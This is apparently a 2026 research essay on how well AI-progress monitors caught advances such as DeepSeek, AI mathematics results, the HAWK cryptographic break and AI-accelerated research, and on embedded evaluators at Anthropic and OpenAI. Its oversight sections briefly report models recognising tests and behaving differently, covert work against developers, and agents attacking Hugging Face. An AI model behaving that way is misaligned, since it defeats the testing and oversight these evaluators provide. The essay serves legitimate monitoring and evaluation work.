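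The 2026 scan looks back at six issues from the 2016 list, including artificial superintelligence. Sutherland and colleagues report that AI has since developed rapidly and now does conservation work that people used to do, such as identifying species and making maps. The 2016 panel chose an important subject, though not an obscure one, since Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had been a bestseller in 2014. But identifying species from photographs is not superintelligence, and a conservation charity that read the 2016 list would not have learned what was coming or when. An issue described this vaguely is easier to count as a success later.

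Mongabay's *15 forces that could reshape conservation in the next 10 years* (2025) argues that scans exist to improve preparedness, not accuracy. Its example is unregulated fishing in the central Arctic, another issue from the 2016 list. An international agreement that took effect in 2021 bans it for at least 16 years. However, the five countries around that ocean had declared in July 2015, before the list appeared, that they would restrain their own fleets. Sutherland and colleagues accept that nobody can tell whether naming an issue affected what happened to it. The review of the 2009 list offers slightly better evidence of an effect. It found that 12 conservation organisations had become more aware of most of the topics and more involved in them, though they might have done so without the scan.

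### A warning system tested like a medical test

Health services scan for new drugs and devices so that they can plan for them. *Assessing the accuracy of forecasting* (Simpson, Hyde and colleagues, 2004) examined the main British system, the National Horizon Scanning Centre, which predicted whether each new technology would have a significant impact. The paper evaluated these predictions like the results of a diagnostic test, comparing them with experts' judgements of each technology's impact three to five years later.

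| Measure | What it asks | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (the same as recall) | Of the technologies that became important, what share had the centre predicted? | 71% | 36–92% |
| Specificity | Of those that did not, what share had it dismissed? | 73% | 64–80% |
| Positive predictive value (the same as precision) | Of those it predicted would be important, what share were? | 14% | 6–30% |
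| Negative predictive value | Of those it dismissed, what share stayed unimportant? | 98% | 92–99% |

These percentages and intervals fit a sample of about 122 technologies, of which only seven became important. If so, the centre would have flagged 36 technologies, including five of the seven, and dismissed the other 86.

As with the AI papers, precision was low mostly because important items were rare. The 98% accuracy of the centre's dismissals is less impressive than it looks, because dismissing all 122 technologies would have been right 94% of the time. The predictions were still useful, since a technology the centre flagged was about six times as likely to become important as one it dismissed. For the evaluator who gains by preparing whenever the chance of danger is above 5%, a flag would justify preparing because it implies a 14% chance, and a dismissal would not.

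The estimate of sensitivity is very uncertain because it is based on only seven important technologies. The true figure could be as low as about a third. If the experts had judged just one of the dismissed technologies important, the estimate would have fallen from 71% to 63%. Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that expert opinion is an imperfect standard. They also point out that early warning can reduce a technology's impact, because its main purpose is to help health services control how new technologies spread. A correct warning can therefore look like a false alarm, as it can in intelligence work. If two of the 31 apparent false alarms were technologies that the health service had held back in time, precision would rise from 14% to 19%.

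The study tested predictions, so a technology the centre never considered would presumably not count as a miss. An AI monitor tested the same way might score well on every paper it assessed and still miss a method that a company kept secret.

### Scans that nobody had asked for

Reviewers of government scanning units have mostly checked whether anyone used the scans, rather than whether the scans were accurate, and the results have been discouraging.

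In 2010, Britain's Cabinet Office scrapped a scanning team that dealt with security (Ross, 2013, *Civil servants have built a telescope*). Two years later Jeremy Heywood, the country's most senior civil servant, asked Jon Day, who chaired the Joint Intelligence Committee, to review scanning across government. Day's main conclusion, quoted in UK Parliament's *Horizon scanning in Government departments* (2013), was that the country had enough resources for scanning but needed better ways of directing the work and using the results.

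Day had expected to find too few trained scanners, but he told MPs that the skills were there (Science and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2013). He said scanners often chose their own subjects and wrote for no particular reader, so potential users could not follow their work. They then threw it "over the wall" to policy staff, and nobody followed it up. He said the defence ministry's long study of global trends was of the highest quality, but most of the rest of government did not know it existed.

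The scans' readers were also part of the problem. In his review, quoted in *New structure to help plan for long term* (Chambers, 2013), Day wrote that ministers and officials were too focused on tactical issues, and that it was hard to interest them in something that might not matter for 50 years, if at all.

The government tried to fix this by making sure that officials would use the scanners' work. Heywood chaired a group of senior officials who met every quarter and could commission studies, and Day chaired a monthly group below it. Papers for Heywood's group were five or six pages long. Day was cautious about whether the arrangement would work. A senior academic had told him that governments had tried to revive this kind of work nine or ten times, probably since the 1950s, and had failed each time.

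In May 2014, UK Parliament's *Flawed 'horizon scanning' programme an 'echo chamber' for Government views* reported that a committee of MPs had criticised the new bodies for consisting entirely of civil servants and having no mechanism for outside challenge. Cabinet Office's *Horizon Scanning* (2014) does record that those who wrote the programme's first papers consulted external experts, but consulting experts on a draft is weaker than giving them a vote, as the conservation scan does. The two reforms may also conflict. A scan with a customer is more likely to be read, but the customer may not commission one on a subject that threatens existing policy.

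Singapore has had more success, and many officials elsewhere regard its foresight system as the most developed in the world. Its Risk Assessment and Horizon Scanning programme began in 2004. Even so, its director, Lock Pin Chew, told Brockmann (2013, *Integrating Foresight into Policy*) that winning officials' support was one of his hardest tasks, because many thought the work useful but were too busy with the present. Workshops where officials applied the methods to their own problems won over some sceptics. Chew also saw a risk in picking projects that managers already liked, since many ideas from foresight are counter-intuitive. He thought such ideas needed backing from the top. Demos Helsinki, a Finnish think tank, finds that every government still struggles to use foresight in decisions, even those of Finland and Singapore after decades of scanning.

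The British government gave MPs examples of scans that had changed policy. According to HM Government, a 2004 study of future flooding significantly influenced its 20-year strategy for flood risk, and a 2006 study of infectious diseases was pivotal to a £55 million investment in new diagnostic technology. Both studies analysed a problem that a department already had and had money to spend on. These are the government's own accounts, and it conceded that it had no firm way to test how effective scanning was. In evidence published by UK Parliament, MPs asked Day for a triumph that only horizon scanning could have produced, and he named work on the shift from rival blocs of states to ungoverned areas that bred terrorism. One MP replied by asking who had forecast the fall of the Berlin Wall.

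### Scanning at the pace of AI

The conservation panel took about three months to turn its September discussion into a published list, which is quick for issues five to ten years away. But at its recent rate, METR's time horizon grows about sevenfold between one yearly scan and the next. The British Government Office for Science's *A Brief Guide to Futures Thinking and Foresight* (2025) still uses Day's definition of horizon scanning, which covers developments "beyond the Parliamentary term", which can last five years.

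The Government Office for Science also published one of the first official looks ahead at frontier AI, *Future Risks of Frontier AI*, in October 2023. It described five scenarios for 2030, from one in which highly capable systems are hard to predict to one in which AI disappoints. Three years later, the disappointing scenario looks very unlikely, but the paper presented it only as a possibility and gave no probabilities, so this doesn't count as an error. Tournament forecasts can be scored, but a set of scenarios this wide will nearly always include one that resembles what happens. Scenarios can help an organisation test its plans against different futures, but they cannot show whether its monitors are any good.

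Some official reporting on AI has become more frequent. The International AI Safety Report was meant to be yearly. Work on the first edition, published in January 2025, stopped on 5 December 2024. About two weeks later, OpenAI announced strong test results for a new model, o3, and the report's chair had to add a note about them. Two shorter updates followed in October and November 2025, before the second full edition in February 2026.

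The AI Security Institute also publishes individual measurements between its larger reports. The policy institute with the hospital plan would need these, because the gap between open-weight and closed models narrowed in less than the year between scans.

Other public bodies treat AI as one subject among many. The Government Office for Science is developing a web application, GOSInsights, where civil servants can look up its data on emerging technologies. Defra (2025), the British environment department, continuously scans for early signs of change and publishes a "bi-annual" report on emerging trends. Defra's arrangement would suit AI better than an annual meeting, as long as somebody can raise an urgent finding without waiting for the next report.

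A yearly scan can still help a safety organisation choose subjects to follow and people to hire, since a few months' delay does little harm to those decisions. The conservation panel's private scoring would work just as well for a monthly shortlist of ten items, but its rule against well-known issues would not. That rule suits a panel that wants to draw attention to neglected subjects, whereas a safety organisation may be in most danger from a well-known development that nobody has planned for. Staff could instead score each item on its likely impact and on whether any current plan accounts for it.

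## Which AI advances did monitors miss or see late?

Nobody has scored AI monitors against the advances that later proved important, as Simpson and colleagues did for Britain's health horizon scanners. The next best evidence is the dated record of particular advances, which shows what outsiders could have read and when, who noticed it, and what anyone did about it. Four advances between 2024 and 2026 surprised many people who follow AI for a living.

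### DeepSeek before January 2025

On 27 January 2025 Nvidia, whose chips most AI companies use, lost almost $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss in US stock market history. Investors were reacting to DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose new model, R1, came close to OpenAI's o1 on tests of reasoning. DeepSeek had also reported spending less than $6 million on the training run for the model R1 was built on. The company had been publishing papers and models for more than a year.

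| Date | What DeepSeek made public | Who responded |
|---|---|---|
| January–February 2024 | Papers on its first large model, on a cheaper way to build such models, and on mathematical reasoning | Mostly other researchers |
| May 2024 | V2, a model priced far below its rivals | Alibaba and Baidu, which cut their own prices that month |
| 20 November 2024 | A preview of a model that reasons before it answers, like OpenAI's o1 | Specialists in Chinese technology |
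| 26 December 2024 | V3, with a detailed technical report | AI engineers, several of whom praised it publicly |
| 20 January 2025 | R1, which anyone could download | Within a week, investors and heads of government |

Specialists understood DeepSeek's progress before R1 came out. In November 2024 ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, translated an interview with DeepSeek's founder as *Deepseek: The Quiet Giant Leading China's AI Race*. Three days before R1's release, Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, published *How has DeepSeek improved the Transformer architecture?*, which explained the changes that let V3 do more with less computing power. At the end of January, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that V3 should have caught people's attention a month earlier, and put it seven to ten months behind comparable American models. He was arguing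 for tighter limits on chip sales to China, and his company competes with DeepSeek, but his figure is close to the gap the AI Security Institute later measured for most of 2025.

Monitors who tracked funding were at a disadvantage in spotting DeepSeek. In 2024 investors and journalists talked about China's "six tigers", the start-ups they expected to lead the field. DeepSeek was not among them, probably because a hedge fund owned it and it was not raising capital.

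The people who reacted in January also misread the cost. In its V3 report, DeepSeek multiplied 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour to reach $5.576 million, and stated that this excluded earlier research and experiments. Many commentators compared the figure with the entire budgets of American companies. Nvidia's shares had regained most of the loss by mid-February.

So noticing and interpretation worked, but only among a few people. The third step failed. Eight months after Alibaba and Baidu cut their prices, most investors and officials had apparently never heard of DeepSeek. Governments then took some time over the fourth step. Italy blocked DeepSeek's app within days over privacy, but the US testing centre didn't publish its evaluation of the models until 30 September 2025, more than eight months after R1 became available to download.

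### Mathematics, from the olympiad to Navier–Stokes

Monitors had much longer notice of advances in mathematics. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave AI an 8% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, by 2025. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expected more sudden progress, gave it at least a 16% chance. Christiano's estimate was close to the experts' average in the 2022 tournament.

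Outsiders relying on the best public test would have underestimated how well AI could do at the July 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. A year earlier, two Google DeepMind systems had scored 28 points out of 42, one short of gold, but people had to translate the problems into a formal language first, and the systems needed up to three days for some of them. Much work still seemed to remain. In 2025 MathArena, a project that tests models on new competition problems, found that the best publicly available model would have scored 13 points, too few for a bronze medal. Within days, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an unreleased model had scored 35 points, exactly the gold threshold. Both models worked in ordinary language and kept to the contest's time limit.

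In October 2025 an OpenAI executive, Kevin Weil, wrongly announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems, replied that the model had found existing solutions in the literature, and that "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution. By early 2026 models really were solving some of Erdős's problems, as the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel recalls in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). But Weil's mistake had made it sensible to discount the next such announcement, and sceptics could still say that perhaps nobody had tried very hard on the problems that were solved.

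The people closest to the models had shifted their expectations further than the public debate had. *The End of Mathematics* (Litt, 2026), by the University of Toronto mathematician Daniel Litt, describes an OpenAI summit in August on the future of mathematics, where participants assumed for the sake of discussion that AI would become robustly superhuman at the subject. Four weeks later, on 8 September, OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution, which about 10,000 agents had found in 88 hours, according to Live Science. LEAP's experts had mostly thought such a result unlikely by 2027. Even OpenAI's staff seem to have been surprised. Patel's interview with the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown (*Noam Brown*, 2026) is headlined with a remark that "we" never want to underestimate the AI again.

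On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. OpenAI withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, Retraction Watch reported. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so it made headway on roughly one in eleven. About 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project, which promotes such checking. In November, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, as Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *AI #196*. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the checkable proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

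Part of the failure came at the first step, because outsiders could not test the unreleased models. But the olympiad result had been public for almost 14 months before the Navier–Stokes result, and most people who saw it misjudged how far the same methods would go. This may be partly because they focused on what the models still could not do. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who finds very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or discover new fields of mathematics. Ord may well be right, but Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability.

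It is less obvious what a safety organisation should have done in July 2025. A gold medal at a school contest is not dangerous in itself, but it was a useful hint that models would soon be strong at any task where a proof or a program can check the answer, which includes much of hacking.

### Hacking and the HAWK signature scheme

On 28 July 2026 Anthropic published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*. Its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack on HAWK, a digital signature method used to prove who sent a message. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard that would withstand quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. The model needed 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing.

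The attack effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. Cryptographers measure strength in bits, and each additional bit doubles the work of breaking a key. Reducing the strength from 128 bits to 64 would therefore divide the work by 2^64, or about 18 billion billion.

Earlier tests had shown hacking skill growing quickly.

- When Cybench came out in August 2024, the best model solved 17.5% of its 40 tasks unaided. By the end of 2025 the best score was far above what the forecasters in Epoch AI's review had expected.
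- In November 2024 Google reported that its agent Big Sleep had found an unknown flaw in SQLite, a database program on most of the world's phones.
- In August 2025, in the final of a contest that the Pentagon's research agency ran, automated systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and 18 real ones that they had not.
- In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to do most of the work in attacks on about 30 organisations.
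- In April 2026 the AI Security Institute ran Mythos Preview through a simulated attack on a company network that takes 32 steps from start to finish. The model completed it in three of ten attempts, and no earlier model had completed it at all.

Someone who followed these results would have expected AI to be strong at hacking by the summer of 2026, but not necessarily at cryptography. The flaws in all these cases were in software or network setup, whereas HAWK's weakness was in its mathematics, so careful programming could not have removed it. The work on Erdős's problems was a better clue, but a monitoring team would probably have filed it under a different heading, if it kept it at all. Physics beginners in Chi's experiment made a similar mistake when they sorted problems by the objects in the question.

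That criticism benefits from hindsight. In early 2026, a team that listed every field in which a computer can check the answers would have had a very long list and no good reason to put signature schemes near the top. A cryptographer on the team might have given them a reason by pointing out that the candidate standards were public, important and only a few years old.

The last two steps went well. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude* (2026) reports that HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after Anthropic's announcement. Nobody had deployed it, so there was nothing to replace. Because standards bodies publish their candidates for people to attack, everyone concerned already knew what a successful attack would mean.

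The response to the next cyber warning was less orderly. In mid-August OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out that one of its models had "critical" cyber capabilities, the highest level in its safety framework. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026), written for the campaign group ControlAI, also cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had just dismantled the team that judges whether a model has reached such a level. ControlAI wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, so its account is not neutral, but the announcement about cyber capabilities came from OpenAI itself.

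### The forecasts of November 2026

The fourth advance is how much AI now speeds up AI research. The AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit, had described this in April 2025 in *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over its own development during 2027. Its forecasters then pushed back their median dates for an AI better than the best human programmers. During 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo's moved to 2029 and Eli Lifland's to about 2032, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch, which worked on the original forecast.

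Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found in February that progress on the measurable predictions was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, a figure they raised to about 75% in July. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. On 16 August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, reported that their dates had hardly changed and that they felt somewhat more confident.

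METR published its assessment of Anthropic on 5 November. Its main estimate, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), was that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). On a combined index of many tests, that meant about 29 points a year instead of about 15. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the extra speed by October 2026. On that guess, AI's help alone would have raised the pace of progress to about 1.7 times its historical rate, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7.

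Five days later Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They had underweighted how much AI already contributed to research. Less than three months earlier, even the fastest version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of a 1.7-fold research speed-up by November at under 4%. They list several possible reasons for the miss but say they could not draw strong conclusions about which was to blame. In August they had already identified one weakness, that nobody knows what length of task on METR's scale corresponds to an AI that can replace a company's programmers.

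Others revised their views in the same fortnight. Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reports that some experts now think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027, because AI is speeding up research and could create a runaway loop. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, writes that the speed-up was much larger than he had realised or expected. Patel, who earlier in the year thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, now expects it by 2030.

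Patel's account of his error is the most useful for a monitor. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, he says he spent a year and a half arguing that models' poor ability to learn on the job limits what they can do. He still believes this, but he had not appreciated how fast models would improve on problems with checkable answers, or how much of AI research consists of such problems. The research is checkable because a new training method either lowers the model's error on fresh text or does not. A listener, Cindy Wu, objects that most of the difficulty lies in defining a good measure. Patel answers that several already exist, including how quickly a model masters an unfamiliar video game.

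Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that models now seem able to manage software tasks about 20 times as long as METR's figure when the results are easy and cheap to check. Its author had expected a ratio of about four.

### Could they have known sooner?

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks many of the people revising their forecasts were correcting for earlier inattention, since OpenAI and Anthropic had been describing the speed-up for months. The dates partly support him. In September OpenAI reported that, among its researchers, the heaviest tenth of AI users had increased their use of coding agents from about $1,000 a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 a day by the end of August. Anthropic reported the same month that Claude was leading more than 26% of its research and development work, up from under 1% in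 February.

But these companies were raising money at the time, and spending on agents reflects enthusiasm at least as much as results. Waiting for an outside check was reasonable, though it caused a delay of about two months. An organisation that distrusted the companies' numbers could still have considered in September what it would do if they were right.

The revisions may go too far. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) largely endorses METR's findings but concludes that people are updating too quickly. He points out that METR measured the automation of AI research, whereas most people with longer forecasts doubt the next stage, in which automated research quickly leads to AI that is superhuman at everything. He also suspects that more computing power for experiments explains part of the acceleration. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI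 in 2027* reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further.

Erdil, who was early on DeepSeek and now works at Google DeepMind, still forecasts much longer timelines. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a conversation with Kokotajlo on 27 November, he puts the chance of an explosive feedback loop in the next three years at 10–20%, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. His median date for full automation is 2040. He accepts that AI is advancing quickly, and expects systems next year that can beat any game on Steam, the largest online games shop. But he thinks the evidence does not yet establish that better AI researchers can produce many years of progress from a fixed stock of chips and data.

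The measurements also conflict. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI's contribution to research is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Naam calculates that the scenario's task lengths are 111 times what OpenAI reports from its own staff's work and 114 times what Google reports, with the gap widening from June to October. Both can be true, and which is the better guide to 2027 depends on how much of AI research resembles a well-defined test.

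Forecasters underestimated the speed-up that METR found in 2026, which counts as a failure here whether or not their new dates are right. If Erdil wins the argument, people may remember November 2026 as a false alarm.

### A trend that monitors called early

Monitors correctly predicted some large changes years in advance. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, forecast when AI would transform the economy by estimating how much companies would spend on training and how much computing a dollar would buy. Tom Davidson later built a related model. In a review quoted in a comment on the forum copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the blogger Scott Alexander judges both forecasters pretty close on spending and the price of computing, which means they more or less foresaw the boom in data centres.

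Forecasters expected better methods to make training about 30% more efficient each year, but the actual rate was about 200%. Over five years, 30% a year compounds to a factor of 3.7 and 200% a year to a factor of 243. Cotra's estimate had come mainly from one paper, which measured progress on an image-recognition task from 2012. Forecasts of money and chips were more successful, probably because outsiders can count these more easily than they can measure progress in research methods.

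In March 2025, Todd argued that all four main ways to improve AI, including longer reasoning and better software for agents, would keep working through 2028. So far they have, but his numerical forecasts for the end of 2026 were too low.

Some forecasts have overestimated AI progress. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the loudest public predictions about AI. By early September it had settled five, and only the prediction of an olympiad gold had come true. The failures included Geoffrey Hinton's warning that radiologists would soon be obsolete and Elon Musk's prediction of an AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Because the website chose the loudest predictions, its list overrepresents extravagant ones, just as a list of surprises overrepresents advances that forecasters underestimated.

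### Reflection 70B

On 5 September 2024 Matt Shumer, who ran a small AI writing company, announced Reflection 70B, calling it the best open-weight model in the world. He said he had made it by training an existing Meta model to notice and correct its own mistakes. Its published scores were higher than those of much larger closed models on several tests, and the story spread widely for a weekend.

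Artificial Analysis tested the downloadable version within two days and found that it did worse than the Meta model it was built on. Shumer blamed a faulty upload and gave testers access to a version on his own servers. That version did better, but users then found signs that it was passing their questions to one of Anthropic's models. He apologised on 10 September. The colleague who had supplied the training data later admitted that he could not reproduce the original scores and had found a bug in the code that produced some of them.

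Reflection's weights were public, so anyone could test the model. An evaluator who rearranged a research programme on the first evening would have wasted the effort, and testing first would have delayed the decision by less than a week. With the Q* rumour of 2023, there was nothing to test.

The Reflection case also makes the slow reaction to DeepSeek easier to forgive. Both announcements came from little-known teams that reported remarkable scores for open-weight models built at a small fraction of the usual cost. But DeepSeek had already published a year of papers and several models that other people had run, while Reflection rested on one announcement. A monitor who knew both histories could have told them apart in an hour or so.

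### Where the failures fell

The table lists the four advances against the four monitoring steps. An empty cell means that the earlier steps had produced little for that step to use.

| Advance | Noticing it | Working out what it changes | Telling the right person | Changing the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Specialists did, from early 2024 | Specialists did; investors misread the cost | Failed | Late |
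| Mathematics | Partly failed, because the best models were unreleased | Failed | | |
| HAWK | Partly failed, because Anthropic found the attack first | Failed | Worked | Worked, within a day |
| AI's speed-up of research | Company figures were public in September | Failed until November | Worked, within days | Too early to tell |

The main failure was at the second step, interpretation, in three cases and at the third step in one. In the three interpretive failures, people had the relevant results but underestimated how quickly models would improve on work that somebody can check. Reading more papers would not have helped much, but a colleague from another field might have.

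Four cases are too few to establish a pattern, and these four are not a random sample. They are famous because they surprised people, and a different selection would have given a different count. Assigning each failure to a step also took judgement. Someone who thinks the companies' September figures were clear enough to act on could reasonably move the last case from the second step to the fourth. The first step is almost certainly under-represented, because an advance that no outsider has noticed yet cannot appear in the table. Such advances are most likely to be at companies with unreleased models.

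## Does placing monitors inside AI companies solve the problem?

People outside an AI company cannot study a method it keeps secret or test a model it has not released. METR's figures suggest that internal models were a few months ahead of public ones in early 2026. Later that year, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside evaluators work on their premises. If those evaluators can report on what they see, other safety organisations might regain some of the lead time they lose to secrecy.

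Evaluators want access partly because testing a finished model misses a lot. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, gives several reasons in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). A model can do harm inside the company long before its release, and the danger depends on the model and on how well the company supervises it. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently. Apollo's main example is an attack that OpenAI's own agents made on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The problem arose early in development, so tests of the finished model could not have caught it.

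Access also changes what an evaluator learns about capabilities. In a public report in August 2026, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research by a factor of less than two. METR read a private version, which *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares with the public one. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher, although it thought the estimate more likely too high than too low. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". Both phrases fit the number, but a forecaster who read only the public version would probably have assumed a smaller speed-up.

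### Anthropic's arrangement with METR

Until 2026, outside testers mostly got a short look at a nearly finished model. That September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised much the same.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a team from METR had started work on these terms. Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious users or competitors, so it would let evaluators see the material and report their conclusions. The biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture are also working as evaluators, with less access and more limited rights to publish.

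According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), METR's six team members use Anthropic equipment and have access to the same kinds of internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove sensitive information in categories fixed beforehand, and it decides which information falls into those categories.

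According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Together they did the work of about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR published its conclusions a week after the work ended.

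METR states in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, which looks broader than the categories in its October announcement. In return, METR could disclose whether the redactions mattered to its findings, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

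This leaves outsiders with estimates they cannot fully check. For example, the 1.9-fold acceleration in Anthropic's scores fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. Whether Anthropic's progress really accelerated 1.9-fold depends on which explanation is right.

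### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose Apollo Research, METR and two organisations that study how AI models behave or work internally, Transluce and Goodfire. All four look mainly at alignment and safeguards.

| Evaluator | What it examines at OpenAI | Time | Main limits on publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
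| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), and later its monitoring | Two assessments planned | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request a delay |
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six staff for four months | The same, and OpenAI must confirm what employees say unless Apollo can establish it independently |
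| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December | Redactions, and no results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Continuing | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

Apollo Research plans two reports. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. If OpenAI will not confirm something an employee said, Apollo can disclose the refusal. Transluce writes in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. It will examine at least one internal-only model but can publish results only about released ones. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings.

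Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to talk to more people and that it expected to deepen the relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the programme but points out that it falls well short of Altman's promise.

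Not all evaluators depend on the companies' money. METR took no payment from Anthropic, although it used free computing credits. By August it had raised about $71 million in commitments from funders over six months. Transluce is also unpaid, although OpenAI covers its computing and workspace. Goodfire is a commercial company, and Mowshowitz thinks its work looks much like a contract for OpenAI.

For capability monitoring, what assessors study matters more than how many of them there are. METR's work at Anthropic measured how fast capabilities were growing. None of the first OpenAI assessments has that purpose, and Transluce may not publish anything about the models that outsiders know least about. Evaluators with access to OpenAI may well notice a jump in capability, but the public will learn of it only if it bears on the question they are studying.

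### Government testers

Government institutes mostly test models from outside the companies, under voluntary agreements like those the US centre signed in May. Their staff can judge results against classified information about threats, which nonprofits can rarely do.

Institutes can also prompt quick repairs. In *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025), OpenAI reported that the US centre had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI fixed them within one business day, but safety organisations heard about the flaws later, if at all, as with most of the AI Security Institute's early results.

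Placing monitors inside companies may become more common. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, included a pledge to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. But an auditor who checks that a company follows its own procedures would not necessarily learn much about its next model.

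### What the law makes companies disclose

Three American states now require frontier developers to disclose some information whether or not they want to.

- California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires published safety frameworks and reports of critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers.
- New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), they must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, and fines reach $1 million for a first violation.
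- Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

These deadlines are short by the standards of a policy institute, but they start when something goes wrong. A safety framework describes how a company intends to manage dangerous capabilities, but the company can comply with it for months without telling anyone outside that an internal model has acquired such a capability.

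California comes closest to requiring such notice. SB 53 requires large developers to regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models. But the law exempts these summaries from public-records requests. From 2027 the office will publish an annual report containing only aggregated, anonymised information about incidents. State officials could therefore learn of a worrying internal model without nonprofits finding out.

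### What happened to examiners inside banks

Anthropic compares its evaluators to resident bank examiners, government staff who work inside the banks they supervise. Large American banks have had them for decades, so banking offers a longer record of this kind of monitoring than AI does.

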